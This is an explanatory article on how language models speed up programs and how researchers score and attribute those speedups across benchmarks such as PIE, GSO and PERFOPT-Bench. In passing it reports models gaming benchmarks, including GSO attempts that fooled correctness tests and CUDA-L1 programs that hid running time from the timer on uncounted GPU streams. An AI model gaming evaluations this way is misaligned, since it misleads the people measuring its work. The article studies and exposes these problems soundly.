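# Constant-Factor Tricks and Algorithmic Gains in Code Sped Up by Language Models

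## How model-generated speedups are made and scored

Program optimization means making a program run faster or use less memory without changing its results. Compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions, do some of this automatically. Programmers do much of the rest by hand. They pick better algorithms, change how the program stores its data and remove wasted work. Researchers have recently given part of that job to large language models, AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and source code and can rewrite a program on request.

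The usual measure of success is speedup, the old running time divided by the new running time on the same inputs. A program that took 10 seconds and now takes 4 has a speedup of 2.5×. A speedup is meaningful only relative to a baseline, which consists of the original program, its compiler settings and the machine it ran on.

A language model can speed up code by finding a better algorithm, switching to a faster way of reading input, turning on a compiler setting, or writing code that suits only the test inputs. These changes can produce the same speedup, so the speedup alone is not enough to tell them apart or to judge how well language models optimize code.

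### From slow program to speedup

Most studies follow the same steps. A researcher gives the model a slow but working program and asks it to make the program faster. The researcher then checks that the new version is equivalent to the original, in practice nearly always by running tests on inputs with known answers. A single wrong output is enough to reject the new version. If it passes, the researcher times both programs and calculates the speedup by dividing the original's running time by the new version's.

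In published results, "correct" means that a program passed the tests. The program may still fail on an input the tests don't cover, so passing them doesn't prove that it is equivalent to the original.

Researchers vary this cycle in two ways that affect the scores. They may draw k candidate programs from the model and score only the fastest correct one, which is called best-of-k. Or they may let the model work as an agent, with tools for editing files and running commands. An agent can time its own attempts and repeat the cycle many times before submitting.

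### Growth rate and constant factors

The standard example comes from *Learning Performance-Improving Code Edits* (Shypula, Madaan and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the PIE dataset. A program reads a number N and prints the sum of all whole numbers from 1 to N. The slow version adds them up in a loop, while the fast version computes N(N+1)/2, which gives the same answer in one step.

The loop performs N additions, so doubling N roughly doubles its running time. Programmers write this as O(N) in big-O notation, which describes only how running time grows with the size of the input. The formula takes the same few operations whether N is ten or ten million, so programmers write its running time as O(1). Replacing the loop with the formula is an algorithmic gain in the strict sense because the new method has a lower growth rate.

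Suppose a programmer keeps the loop but makes each addition twice as fast. The loop now takes half the time for every N, but doubling N still doubles the running time. This is a constant-factor gain, a saving that doesn't change how quickly the running time grows with N.

The size of the speedup does not reveal which kind of gain produced it. Take some made-up but plausible figures: each addition takes one nanosecond, and starting the program, reading the input and printing the answer take one millisecond in total. The speedups then look like this:

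| N | Loop with additions at half the cost | Loop replaced by the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.00× | 1.00× |
| 1,000,000 | 1.33× | 2.00× |
| 1,000,000,000 | 2.00× | 1,001× |

On small inputs, neither edit noticeably changes the runtime, because fixed overhead takes much longer than the loop. A 2× speedup could come from the formula on medium inputs or from the faster loop on large ones. The choice of test inputs therefore strongly affects how much a better algorithm appears to help.

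### PIE: contest programs in a simulator

Shypula and colleagues built PIE from programs submitted to online programming contests. They followed each programmer's successive accepted solutions to a problem and kept pairs in which the later program ran more than 10% faster than the earlier one. The test set has 978 such pairs from 41 problems, all in C++. The model receives the slower program, and the faster one shows what a human achieved. A typical problem in the test set has about 100 test cases.

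Timing was a serious problem. The researchers used a standard benchmarking tool to compare each of 500 programs with an identical copy of itself. The speedup should have been exactly 1×, but noise from the machine produced an average of 1.12×, and 1.91× for the top 5% of pairs. They therefore ran PIE in gem5, a simulator that imitates a processor in detail and gives the same time on every run. They also compiled every program with -O3, an aggressive optimization setting, so any speedup comes on top of what the compiler already does.

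The best model was a version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 trained further on PIE's examples and on synthetic ones. Its average speedup, using the best of eight samples, was 6.86×, compared with 3.66× for the human programmers in the test pairs. A sample that failed the tests or ran slower than the original counted as 1×.

That comparison gives the model eight attempts and counts only the best one. With a single attempt, the same model averaged 3.02×, below the human figure, and only 62% of its programs passed the tests. The extra training mattered even more. Without it, GPT-3.5 reached at most 2.19× with eight attempts, even when the prompt included slow and fast versions of similar programs from PIE.

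GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, so these numbers no longer show what current models can do. PIE also covers only contest programs, which are short, self-contained, and usually written to solve one problem once. Later benchmarks test models on software that people maintain and use, where the model must first find which part of a large codebase is slow.

### GSO: matching an expert's patch

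Shetty, Jain and colleagues (2025) assembled one of these, *GSO*, from the histories of 10 open-source codebases. They used a language model to find past changes where a developer had sped up the software, and to write performance tests for the affected code. They ran the tests on the code before and after each change, kept the cases with a clear improvement, and reviewed them by hand. This left 102 tasks. Around 60% require changes outside Python, mostly in lower-level languages such as C.

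The agent gets the codebase from before the developer's change, along with one performance test. Other performance tests stay hidden until the evaluation. The agent's instructions are to make "general performance improvements" and to avoid optimizing for the specific inputs in the test it sees. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI benchmarks, gives the full prompt on its page *GSO*.

GSO's main score, Opt@1, is the share of tasks on which a single attempt succeeds, not an average of speedups. A patch succeeds if it passes the correctness checks and achieves at least 95% of the human expert's speedup, so the required speedup differs by task. *PerfAgent* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that half of the expert patches make the code at least 2.43× faster.

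When GSO came out in May 2025, no model reached a 5% success rate, and ten attempts per task raised the rate only to about 15%. Claude Opus 4.5 was the first model to reach 25%, according to a winter update from the benchmark's team (GSO, 2025). The newest results are on Stanford AIMS Lab's *GSO*, an undated page that collects the official run reports. It lists Claude Opus 4.7 at 44.1%, Claude Opus 4.6 at 42.4% on its high setting and GPT-5.5 at 40.2%. All three were available by May 2026, so later models may well score higher.

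Some of these successes are not real optimizations. Shetty and Jain (2025) found that up to 30% of a model's attempts gamed the benchmark in ways that correctness tests missed. The GSO leaderboard now has a second, "hack-adjusted" column that penalizes these attempts.

A score also depends on the tools around the model. Deng and colleagues built PerfAgent, a workflow that does not let the agent stop at its first working patch. After each submission, it rebuilds the code, runs the relevant tests, and returns the measured speedup with a summary from a profiler, a tool that records where a program spends its time. On GSO, GPT-5.1's hack-adjusted score was 19.6% with a widely used general-purpose agent framework and 39.2% with PerfAgent. Five runs of the ordinary framework, with the best one chosen using the hidden tests, reached only 26.5%, so more attempts alone did not explain the gain.

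In one of their runs, for example, the task was to speed up a function that replaces one piece of text with another in every string of an array. The function is part of NumPy, a Python library for numerical computing.

- On the first turn the model added a shortcut in the C code for a common case, for a speedup of 1.40×.
- On the second it added another shortcut in the Python code, which skipped a conversion step and brought the total to 2.36×.
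- The profiler still showed heavy costs from creating a temporary object for every string. On the third turn the model wrote a dedicated C routine that avoided them, and the speedup jumped to 5.56×.
- On the fourth it removed a repeated scan for the length of each string and reached 5.87×.
- A fifth attempt came out at 5.85×, so the workflow kept the fourth.

An agent that stopped after the first passing patch would have missed most of this speedup, and the ordinary framework stopped at the first shortcut it found.

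Scores can also depend on hardware. Shetty and colleagues argue that comparing a patch with the expert's patch on the same machine largely cancels out differences between machines, but the expert patch's own speedup can vary with the hardware. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, reran the expert patches three times on each of four types of cloud machine. The expert's version beat the original every time in 91 of the 102 tasks. GSO itself requires a speedup of about 1.2× on each test of a task, and the expert's version met that requirement every time in only 39 tasks. On the others, a model can pass by matching an expert speedup that shrinks or disappears on a different processor.

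### PERFOPT-Bench: hidden tests and an audit

GSO reports how often agents catch up with an expert, but not how much time they save. *PERFOPT-Bench* (Cui, Ma and colleagues, July 2026) goes back to scoring the speedup itself. Cui, Ma and colleagues planted performance problems in 12 C codebases with a median size of about 15,000 lines. These problems include poor compiler settings, memory access patterns that use the processor's cache poorly, and loops that handle one number at a time where the hardware could handle several. The agent reads a description of the problem and edits the code. A hidden evaluator then compiles the original and edited versions, checks their outputs and times them.

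Cui and colleagues add a review step that PIE did not have. An automated screen flags suspicious results, and an expert then inspects the code and the record of the agent's actions. If a speedup exploits the benchmark, they discard it and rerun the task under stricter rules. They count a result as a "verified speedup" only if it passes this review.

The score for each of the seven tested combinations of model and agent framework is a geometric mean, which multiplies the speedups on n tasks and takes the nth root. The scores range from 3.1× for DeepSeek-V4 Pro to 9.9× for GLM-5.1, both in the OpenCode framework.

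The top figure is misleading as a ranking because GLM-5.1 has valid results on only 10 of the 12 tasks, and no other combination got beyond 2.3× on either of the two it is missing. GPT-5.5 in the same framework has a lower mean, 9.2× over 11 tasks. But on the nine tasks that both completed, the published figures work out to about 13.7× for GPT-5.5 and 9.8× for GLM-5.1. Each combination also had only one scored run per task, so small differences may be due to chance.

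### The edits behind the number

The size of a speedup is a poor guide to its source, as two of the GSO cases show. On the benchmark's project page, Shetty and colleagues describe a task in Pillow, an image library, where counting the frames in a file was slow. OpenAI's o4-mini stopped loading every frame and instead followed the file's internal pointers from one frame to the next. This lowered the growth rate from O(n²) to O(n) in the number of frames and gave a speedup of about 4.2×. The NumPy routine had a larger speedup, 5.87×, which came from doing less work on each string, though it still has to visit every string in the array.

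A single rewrite often mixes both kinds of gain. In one of PIE's examples, the program reads a list of ranges and counts the numbers that lie in all of them. The slow version stores the endpoints in two lists and sorts both, which takes O(n log n) time. The model's version keeps track of the largest start and the smallest end as it reads, which takes O(n) time and needs no lists. It also reads its input with C's scanf, which is often faster than the standard C++ method in the original. The timer gives one speedup for the whole rewrite, so it doesn't separate the gains from avoiding the sort, avoiding the lists, and changing how the input is read.

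## Dividing one speedup among the edits that produced it

To separate the gains in a rewrite like this, it helps to write the running time as a sum of three parts:

running time = fixed cost + I/O cost + computing cost

A program's running time has three parts. The fixed time is what the program takes whatever its input, mostly for starting up. The I/O (input-output) time is spent reading the input and printing the answer, and the computing time is the rest. In PIE's range-counting program, switching from cin, the standard C++ way to read input, to C's scanf reduces the I/O time. Replacing the two sorts with a single pass reduces the computing time.

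### A worked example

In an invented example, the original program takes 100 milliseconds (ms), of which 10 ms is fixed overhead, 40 ms is reading and 50 ms is computing. The switch to scanf cuts reading to 10 ms, and the single pass cuts computing to 2 ms.

| Program | Fixed | I/O | Computing | Total | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 ms | 40 ms | 50 ms | 100 ms | 1.00× |
| scanf only | 10 ms | 10 ms | 50 ms | 70 ms | 1.43× |
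| Single pass only | 10 ms | 40 ms | 2 ms | 52 ms | 1.92× |
| Both | 10 ms | 10 ms | 2 ms | 22 ms | 4.55× |

Multiplying the speedups from each edit alone gives 2.75×, well short of the actual 4.55×. Each edit alone leaves the other slow part in place, which limits its speedup. With the slow reading still there, even an algorithm that took no time would give only 2×. Once the reading is fast, the single pass takes the program from 70 ms to 22 ms, a speedup of 3.18×.

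The credit each edit gets therefore depends on which one comes first. Speedups do multiply along a single path from the old program to the new one: 1.43 × 3.18 and 1.92 × 2.36 both come to 4.55. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which gives each edit a percentage of the total:

| Order | Share of I/O edit | Share of algorithm edit |
|---|---|---|
| I/O edit first | 24% | 76% |
| Algorithm edit first | 57% | 43% |
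| Average of the two orders | 40% | 60% |

Every row describes the same program, so a researcher could report 57% to show that the model mostly swapped input functions, or 24% to show the opposite.

Averaging over the orders removes that choice. The result is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. With k edits there are k! possible orders, and the formula is:

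share of edit i = (1/k!) × the sum, over all orders, of the gain from adding edit i at its place in that order

*Concorde* (2025), a paper on predicting processor performance, gives a more extreme example of the problem. It compares the effects of shrinking a processor's cache, a small fast memory, and shrinking the queue that holds its pending memory reads. When the cache shrinks first, the queue seems to matter about nine times as much as the cache, but when the queue shrinks first, its effect looks negligible. The order matters because either resource can make up for a lack of the other, so the processor slows down badly only when both are small. The Shapley value gives them similar shares of the slowdown.

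Ten edits can be applied in about 3.6 million orders, but those orders pass through only 1,024 different versions of the program. *Concorde* estimates its averages from a few hundred random orders.

A simpler solution in the worked example is to count the milliseconds each edit saves. The I/O edit saves 30 ms and the algorithm edit saves 48 ms, in either order, and together they save 78 ms. The savings add up because the two edits affect separate parts of the running time, which isn't always the case. In the summing program at N = one billion, the loop takes one second. Halving the time per addition saves half a second, and the formula saves the full second. Doing both saves only one second, because the formula leaves no loop to speed up.

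The real PIE program is also messier than the example, because the model removed the lists as well. A program can't sort numbers it hasn't kept, so the sorting has to be removed before the lists, which rules out some orders of the three edits.

Such bundling is common in PIE's own examples. Shypula and colleagues show five of the model's edits, and three of them switch to C's input and output functions while also changing something else. One of these programs prints the 2k−1 whole numbers centred on x. The slow version searches through about two million numbers to find x, and the fast version goes straight to the right range. Another program prints a similar list, and the fast version no longer checks before each space whether it has reached the last number. In all three captions, the researchers credit the other change and don't mention the switch to C's functions. In the remaining two examples,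 the slow program already used those functions.

### The scaling test

Dividing the saved milliseconds among the edits shows how much time each one saved on one set of inputs, but not whether an edit made running time grow more slowly as inputs get larger. A researcher can test that by timing the program before and after the edit on increasingly large inputs.

Suppose the running time on an input of size n is roughly T(n) = a·n^b. The exponent b sets the growth rate, and a is the constant factor. Dividing the old time by the new one gives the speedup:

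S(n) = (a_old / a_new) · n^(b_old − b_new)

If an edit changes only the constant factor, the exponents cancel and the speedup is the same at every input size n. If it lowers the exponent by one, for example from n² to n, the speedup doubles each time n doubles.

*Agentic Code Optimization via Compiler-LLM Cooperation* (Mikek, Vashchilenko and colleagues, 2026) includes a program that illustrates the different patterns. The program counts the 1s in the binary form of every number from 1 to k and adds up the counts, which takes O(k log k) time.

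- Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrote the source code to handle each binary digit position with a formula. This takes O(log k) time, so the speedup grows in proportion to k.
- The same model also edited the program in the compiler's intermediate representation (IR), a form between source code and machine instructions. There it replaced the inner loop with a built-in bit-counting operation. On a processor that supports this directly, the program takes O(k) time, and the speedup grows only as fast as log k.
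- The compiler then arranged for the processor to count several numbers at once. On suitable hardware this gives another factor of four, whatever the value of k.

The second pattern is hard to detect because doubling k from 100,000 to 200,000 raises log k by only 6%, less than the average timing error that led Shypula and colleagues to use a simulator. PIE's switch from sorting to a single pass also removes only a factor of log n, so going from a thousand ranges to a million would only about double the gain. A useful test therefore needs a very wide range of sizes. Mikek and colleagues have a model write a script that generates inputs of any requested size, and time each program on five inputs spanning several orders of magnitude.

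The formula also leaves out the fixed overhead, which can make a constant-factor gain look algorithmic. The speedup of the faster summing loop, for example, rose from 1.00× to 2.00× as N grew. Subtracting this overhead from both times, or using only large inputs, avoids this mistake.

Reading the input can cause the opposite mistake, making an algorithmic gain look like a constant-factor one. Suppose a program reads a sorted list and looks up one number in it. Replacing a search through every entry with a binary search, which halves the remaining list at each step, is an algorithmic gain. But the program still has to read the whole list, so the full program's speedup soon levels off as the list grows. Timing only the search would show that its speedup keeps growing.

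An edit that halves the memory a program needs may cause a sudden jump in speedup at input sizes where the new version fits in the cache and the old one doesn't. The jump shrinks again once neither version fits, though it can look like the start of a growing speedup.

Contest problems also limit the test because they cap the size of the input. In one of PIE's examples, the task is to compute the factorial of n and reduce it to a remainder. The slow program computes every factorial up to about 100,000 before printing the one it needs, while the fast program stops at n. The slow program takes about the same time for every input, so the speedup is large for small n and nearly disappears as n approaches 100,000. The formula would give the edited program a worse growth rate, even though it never does more work than the original.

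Software libraries often have several input sizes. *SWE-Opt* (2026), a benchmark for optimizing whole codebases, includes a task where the measured improvement varies with both a "rolling size" and a stride. A researcher who varied only one of these would miss the effect of the other.

### Undoing edits one at a time

When a rewrite contains many edits, it may be unclear which ones made the program faster. A common way to find out is to undo one edit in the finished program and time the result. If the program slows down, that edit was contributing to the speedup.

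The shares from this method don't add up to 100%. In the worked example, undoing the switch to scanf takes the program from 22 ms to 52 ms, and undoing the single pass takes it to 70 ms. Each edit gets the gain it would produce if applied last, so the shares add up to 133%. Testing each edit alone on the original program gives shares that add up to only 67%. Undoing edits can also miss some of them. If either of two edits is enough to remove a bottleneck, undoing just one doesn't slow the program, so both look useless.

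Researchers in genetic improvement dealt with these problems before language models were used to speed up code. Their tools make random edits to a program, keep the variants that pass the tests and run fastest, and combine them over many generations. *Understanding the Power of Evolutionary Computation for GPU Code Optimization* (Liou, Awan and colleagues, 2022) examines one such tool's edits to a hand-tuned GPU program that aligns DNA sequences. The best version improved performance by 28.9% and contained 1,394 edits.

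Liou and colleagues went through the edits in turn and dropped each one whose removal reduced performance by less than 1%. Dropped edits stayed out while later ones were tested, so if two edits did the same job, they kept one. Only 17 edits remained, and these still gave a 28% improvement.

They then tested each of the 17 edits in two ways, by adding it to the original program and by removing it from the full set. If the two effects matched, they classed the edit as independent. Five edits were independent and were worth 7% together. The other twelve were worth 17%, and most of that came from a group of four that changed how the GPU's threads exchange data. One of the four makes every thread write its data to shared memory. Two others make the threads read from there, and the program fails its tests if it has either of these without the first. The fourth works only with all the others in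 place.

This is a problem for the Shapley value, because an order that starts with one of the dependent edits produces a broken program, which has no valid speedup. Liou and colleagues instead tried all 4,096 combinations of the twelve edits, though they warn that this approach won't scale well beyond about twenty. They found no such interactions affecting performance in an earlier, untuned version of the same program, or in a simulation of a virus spreading through the lungs.

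Some apparent interactions between edits come from the timer. *CUDA-L1* (2025) trained a language model to speed up GPU programs. It then timed all 16 combinations of four edits in one of the model's programs, which runs a type of neural network. Recording the GPU's operations in advance, so that they launch together, gave a 2.0× speedup alone. Moving the work to a separate stream, or queue of GPU operations, gave 1.0× alone. Both edits together gave 262×, and all four gave 446×.

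The first version of the paper presented this as two optimizations that unlock each other. A revised version reports that the benchmark timed only the main stream and that 82 of the 250 generated programs exploited this by running work on other streams. After the researchers fixed the timer, the largest speedup on any task at that level of the benchmark was 24.9×. The edit identified from the 16 timings did produce the measured speedup, but almost certainly by hiding most of the running time from the timer rather than reducing it.

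Undoing edits in sequence avoids the broken combinations. *KLineage* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) does this with GPU programs written by experts. A language model removes or weakens one optimization at a time, and the system accepts each simpler program only if it passes validation. In reverse, the accepted steps lead from a naive program to the expert one through versions that all work. Zhang and colleagues use these steps to teach models when each optimization applies, not to divide up the time saved. Timing every version would give a valid division, but only for that order of edits, which may not be the order the expert followed.

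### Atomic edits

A language model can also split a large rewrite into smaller steps. *LLM Program Optimization via Retrieval Augmented Search* (Anupam, Shypula and Bastani, 2025) introduces AEGIS, a method that relies on "atomic edits", which are pairs of equivalent programs that differ by roughly one optimization.

Anupam and colleagues derived these edits from pairs of slow and fast programs in PIE's training data. A model first lists the differences between the two programs, then applies them to the slow program one at a time, producing a chain of intermediate programs. Finally, it rewrites the description of each change so that it applies to other programs.

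To speed up a new program, AEGIS finds eight relevant atomic edits and asks the model to apply each one. It keeps the fastest correct result and repeats the process for four rounds. Anupam and colleagues compared this with the same search using complete pairs of slow and fast programs as examples. They measured an edit's size by the number of characters changed from one round to the next.

| Model | Speedup, complete pairs | Speedup, atomic edits | Edit size, complete pairs | Edit size, atomic edits |
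|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.03× | 6.08× | 258 | 213 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 8.70× | 5.37× | 260 | 194 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 9.18× | 6.48× | 296 | 263 |

The smaller steps are easier to follow, but the final programs are slower. Edit sizes differ most in the first round, where complete pairs lead to edits of about 500 to 600 characters and atomic edits lead to ones of about 250 to 400.

One of their examples shows how atomic edits could help attribute a speedup. With complete pairs, GPT-4o replaced cin and cout and added a check that skips needless updates, all in the first round, and the final speedup was 10.06×. With atomic edits, it worked on the input and output in the first three rounds and added the check in the fourth, for a final speedup of 9.58×. Timing the program before and after the fourth round would separate the effect of the check from that of the I/O edits, at least for that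 order.

Anupam and colleagues report speedups and edit sizes, but they don't add up the time saved by each kind of edit. Doing so would require care, because a step may contain several optimizations or none, and a chain of intermediate programs may not end at the fast program it is meant to explain. A researcher would also have to test every program in the chain for correctness before trusting its timing.

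### Existing measurements

The study by Mikek and colleagues comes closest to a full attribution, splitting the speedup according to the level of code the model edited. Their system can rewrite a C program as source code, compiler intermediate representation (IR) or assembly. On a random sample of 100 contest programs, the average speedup over the compiler's -O3 setting was 1.248×. Source edits contributed 1.222×, IR edits 1.012× and assembly edits 1.010×. On a logarithmic scale, source edits account for about 90% of the gain.

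Mikek and colleagues caution that these contributions are "neither independent nor cleanly distinguishable", since an edit at one level can enable or prevent an edit at another. The system reached a 1.04× speedup when restricted to IR edits, a larger gain than those edits contributed in the full system. But the restricted system could also spend its whole budget on IR edits, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of interactions between levels.

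Source-level optimization also combines every kind of edit that matters here. The largest speedup in the study was 1,384×, for a program that finds a path through a grid. Mikek and colleagues highlight a change that reserves memory for the whole grid at once instead of row by row. On a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 squares, this avoids about a thousand memory requests, but the program still must read a million squares, so the change can hardly explain most of the speedup. They say other edits, including a simpler search, also helped, but they don't give separate timings.

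Other studies remove parts from the optimizing system instead of edits from the program. *Optimizing CUDA like a Human* (2026) tests a system for speeding up GPU programs on 42 tasks. Its tree search, which helps it escape dead ends, improved the results by 26%, while a memory of earlier attempts added a statistically insignificant 6%. These figures help people build better systems, but they don't show which edits made the programs faster.

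No study appears to have divided the time saved in model-generated speedups among the kinds of edits that produced it. The arithmetic already exists in *Understanding Robustness of Model Editing in Code LLMs* (2025), which splits a change in test success between programs that don't compile and programs that compile but fail, averaging over the two possible orders. For a rewrite with two separable edits, a researcher would need to write and time only two extra programs, each with one of the edits. The work grows quickly with more edits, and the researcher also has to decide where one edit ends and the next begins.

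## How often each kind of edit appears

Several studies have counted the kinds of edits models make, which is much easier than timing each edit separately. The counts don't measure how much time each kind saves. Each study also uses its own categories, so the same edit can count as algorithmic in one study and not in another.

### PIE's count of 120 rewrites

Shypula and colleagues randomly sampled 120 rewrites from their best model, the fine-tuned GPT-3.5, and sorted the changes by hand into four categories. The counts below are inferred from the published percentages, which fit a total of 123 changes.

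| Category | Share | Implied count | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | 34.15% | 42 | Dynamic programming (storing and reusing partial results) instead of recursion, formulas, bit operations, fewer redundant checks |
| Input and output | 26.02% | 32 | scanf and printf instead of cin and cout |
| Data structures | 21.14% | 26 | Arrays instead of vectors, direct access instead of pointers, hash maps |
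| Miscellaneous | 18.70% | 23 | Code cleanup, fewer initializations, constants instead of costly function calls |

If every pair has at least one label, at most three of the 120 have more than one. But PIE's example rewrites often combine an I/O edit with another change, and their captions describe only the other change. If the researchers labelled the sample the same way, the model changed I/O in more than 26% of its rewrites.

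The categories also don't separate algorithmic gains from constant-factor ones. Removing a redundant check or using bit operations usually saves only a constant factor, but both count as algorithmic here. Replacing a Binary Indexed Tree, a structure that keeps running totals of a changing list, with something simpler also counts as algorithmic, though it can save time on small inputs without lowering the growth rate of the running time.

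The data-structure category has the opposite problem. It includes both small edits, like swapping a vector for an array, and the use of a hash map, a table that finds an entry in roughly constant time regardless of its size. A program that searches a whole list for each of n items takes O(n²) time, and a hash map can reduce that to about O(n). The share of strictly algorithmic gains could therefore be higher or lower than 34%. None of the four categories clearly fits the 10 pairs that ran faster because the model made arrays smaller, an edit that may depend on the test inputs.

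The sample is also small. If the 123 changes were independent, the margin of error on the algorithmic share would be about 8 percentage points, and the lead of algorithmic edits over I/O edits could be due to chance. Like PIE's speedups, the count is now mainly of historical interest.

### Edit counts and time saved

Even with perfect labels, a count gives an edit that saved a microsecond the same weight as one that saved nearly the whole running time. *A Problem-Oriented Perspective and Anchor Verification for Code Optimization* (Ye, Ma and colleagues, 2024) reports speedups for seven types of edit to contest programs, measured in the same simulator as PIE, and these figures show how much the equal weighting matters.

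Four of the types are "global", meaning they change the algorithm or the main data structure. These gave speedups of 5.1×, 8.5×, 12.2× and 15.4×. The other three are "local". Loop unrolling gave a speedup of 1.8×, better memory access 2.1× and better cache use 3.3×.

Suppose a model makes one edit of each type, in seven programs that each take 100 ms. The share of the credit that goes to each group depends on what the researcher adds up:

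| What is added up | Four global edits | Three local edits |
|---|---|---|
| Number of edits | 57% | 43% |
| Milliseconds saved | 68% | 32% |
| Logarithm of the speedup | 78% | 22% |
| Speedup above 1× | 90% | 10% |

The last row is closest to PIE's score, because an average of speedups gives the most weight to the largest ones. Local edits make up 43% of the changes in this example but contribute only 10% of the average gain.

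A program that spends most of its time reading input gains more from a constant-factor trick that speeds up reading than from a better algorithm. Some edits save almost no time, including most of those in the GPU program that Liou and colleagues studied.

### Same-programmer and cross-programmer pairs

The mix of edits a model makes may depend on the examples it learned from. Each PIE pair comes from a single programmer, and programmers often keep their first approach and tune it. Ye and colleagues built a second dataset, PCO, by pairing solutions from different programmers to the same problem. PCO covers the same 1,474 problems as PIE and has the same number of pairs, about 78,000, selected for the largest speedups on each problem.

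Ye and colleagues labelled 100 randomly drawn pairs from the datasets by hand. Most PCO pairs changed the overall algorithm. A smaller share of PIE pairs did, and they describe PIE's improvements as mostly incremental. GPT-4's labels showed the same pattern, but it classed more pairs as algorithmic than the humans did because it tended to treat any large change as algorithmic.

Their examples show that "global" doesn't always mean a lower growth rate. One problem is to find where to cut a list of numbers so that the sums of the two parts are as close as possible. One programmer's two versions both store the running total at every position, and the second searches from the other end. Another programmer's version updates the total as it goes, without storing every value. Ye and colleagues call this a more efficient algorithm, but all three versions take O(N) time.

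In another example, a single programmer replaced a recursive method with sorting and binary search, which the researchers say lowered the growth rate from O(N²) to O(N log N). Pairs from one programmer can therefore contain algorithmic gains too.

To see what difference the pairs make, Ye and colleagues trained the same models on each dataset. These are the results for Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, an open-weight model, with one attempt per program:

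| | Trained on same-programmer pairs | Trained on cross-programmer pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Average speedup | 2.95× | 5.22× |
| Programs that passed the tests | 47% | 62% |
| Correct and at least 10% faster | 31% | 59% |
| Average speedup among those | about 7.2× | about 8.2× |

The last row is calculated from the other figures. Failed and slower programs count as 1×, as in PIE, so nearly all of the gain comes from the programs in the third row. The model trained on cross-programmer pairs sped up almost twice as many programs, but its typical speedup on those programs was only slightly larger. Most of the increase from 2.95× to 5.22× therefore came from succeeding more often. The extra successes may have been on harder programs, though, in which case the typical speedup would understate how much the edits improved.

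Choosing the pairs with the largest speedups explains little of the difference. Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, a smaller model, achieved a speedup of 2.80× when trained on PIE, 4.56× when trained on randomly chosen cross-programmer pairs, and 4.73× when trained on the cross-programmer pairs with the largest speedups.

Ye and colleagues also trained the 7B model on two parts of PCO, each with 40% of the pairs. Training on the pairs whose programs differed most in structure gave a 4.48× speedup, and training on those that differed least gave 3.75×. Larger rewrites were thus more useful as examples, but even the smaller ones worked better than the full PIE dataset.

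The experiment shows that training examples have a large effect on how well a model optimizes code. It gives weaker evidence about how often models make each kind of edit, because Ye and colleagues classified edits in the training pairs, not in the trained models' rewrites. A model trained on programmers' faster solutions can learn their habits, such as using faster input code, as well as their algorithms.

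### Coding agents' pull requests

For software that people maintain, the best counts come from pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project's maintainers can merge or reject. In *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?*, Peng, Calvo and colleagues (2026) compared 1,130 performance pull requests by coding agents with 1,130 by humans, matching the two groups week by week. All come from public projects on the code-hosting site GitHub and date from December 2024 to June 2026.

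Three language models each assigned every pull request one of 59 optimization patterns, grouped into nine categories. Peng and colleagues kept a label if at least two models agreed, which left 1,049 agent and 1,034 human pull requests. Three of the categories are most relevant here:

| Category | Agents | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Memory and data locality | 33.2% | 33.3% |
| Algorithm-level | 21.2% | 20.8% |
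| I/O and synchronization | 8.8% | 12.0% |

I/O had the largest gap between agents and humans of the nine categories. Loop transformations, such as unrolling, were the rarest, with four agent pull requests.

Peng and colleagues caution that similar choices don't prove that agents are as skilled as humans. Agents may have learned from human code which opportunities to look for, and so may miss the same ones humans miss.

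As in PIE, giving each change a single label obscures the fact that some changes combine several kinds of edit. The models failed to agree on a label for 177 pull requests. Peng and colleagues read 20 of these and found that about half spanned several categories.

Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Merged, Not Measured*, looked at 1,262 performance fixes that six agents had proposed in 582 projects up to October 2025. Language models screened the candidates, and then two researchers coded each fix independently, with a third settling disagreements. They recorded up to three methods per fix and counted the first as the main one:

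| Main method | Share of fixes |
|---|---|
| Caching (storing a result for reuse) | 20% |
| Changing how tasks run at the same time | 10% |
| Removing redundant work | 8% |
| Replacing calls to library functions | 8% |
| Changing the algorithm | 6% |
| Changing the data structure | 5% |
| Tuning I/O or database queries | 5% |

The remaining fixes used other methods, such as batching requests or delaying work until it is needed. The mix also varied by agent. Caching was the main method in 26% of fixes by OpenAI's Codex and by Devin, another coding agent, but in only 14% of those by GitHub Copilot.

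Algorithm changes account for 6% of these fixes and 21% of the agents' pull requests in the other study. The studies differ in both their samples and their categories. For example, an agent might make a recursive function store results it has already computed, which may cut the running time from exponential to linear. Studies could classify this edit differently. Shypula and colleagues count a switch from recursion to dynamic programming as algorithmic, while Qi and colleagues have a separate category for caching, and Peng and colleagues put caching under memory.

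An edit can also count towards a category without having its intended effect. In one fix to wavesurfer.js, a library that displays audio, Codex added a cache so that zooming wouldn't recompute the sound's frequencies. The new code checks a stored value that it never sets, so the program still recomputes the frequencies each time it draws decoded audio. The project's owner merged the fix after four minutes, without a review or comment.

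Every count also depends on how the researchers found the pull requests. Both of these studies build on AIDev, a public collection of agents' pull requests. In one subset of 33,596, AIDev labels 340 as performance work. *How Do Agentic AI Systems Address Performance Optimizations?* (2025) searched the same subset with keywords and a language model and found 1,221 performance pull requests on 52 topics.

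### How often anyone measured the gain

Unlike a benchmark task, a pull request doesn't require a speedup, so Peng and colleagues checked whether each one gave any evidence that the change helped, and if so, what kind.

| | Agents | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Gave some evidence | 82.3% | 80.6% |
| *Of those with evidence:* | | |
| Mainly reasoning about the code | 51.4% | 39.3% |
| Mainly a benchmark | 46.1% | 57.2% |
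| Any performance figure | 50.9% | 52.4% |
| A running time or latency | 35.0% | 39.0% |

Only about 42% of all pull requests in each group, including those without evidence, included any performance figure. About 29% of the agents' pull requests and 32% of the humans' included a running time or latency (the delay before a response). Most of the pull requests therefore have no reported speedup to divide among their edits.

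These figures are approximate. Peng and colleagues used an automatic text search, which can't read screenshots, and 11 of the 88 matches they checked were false.

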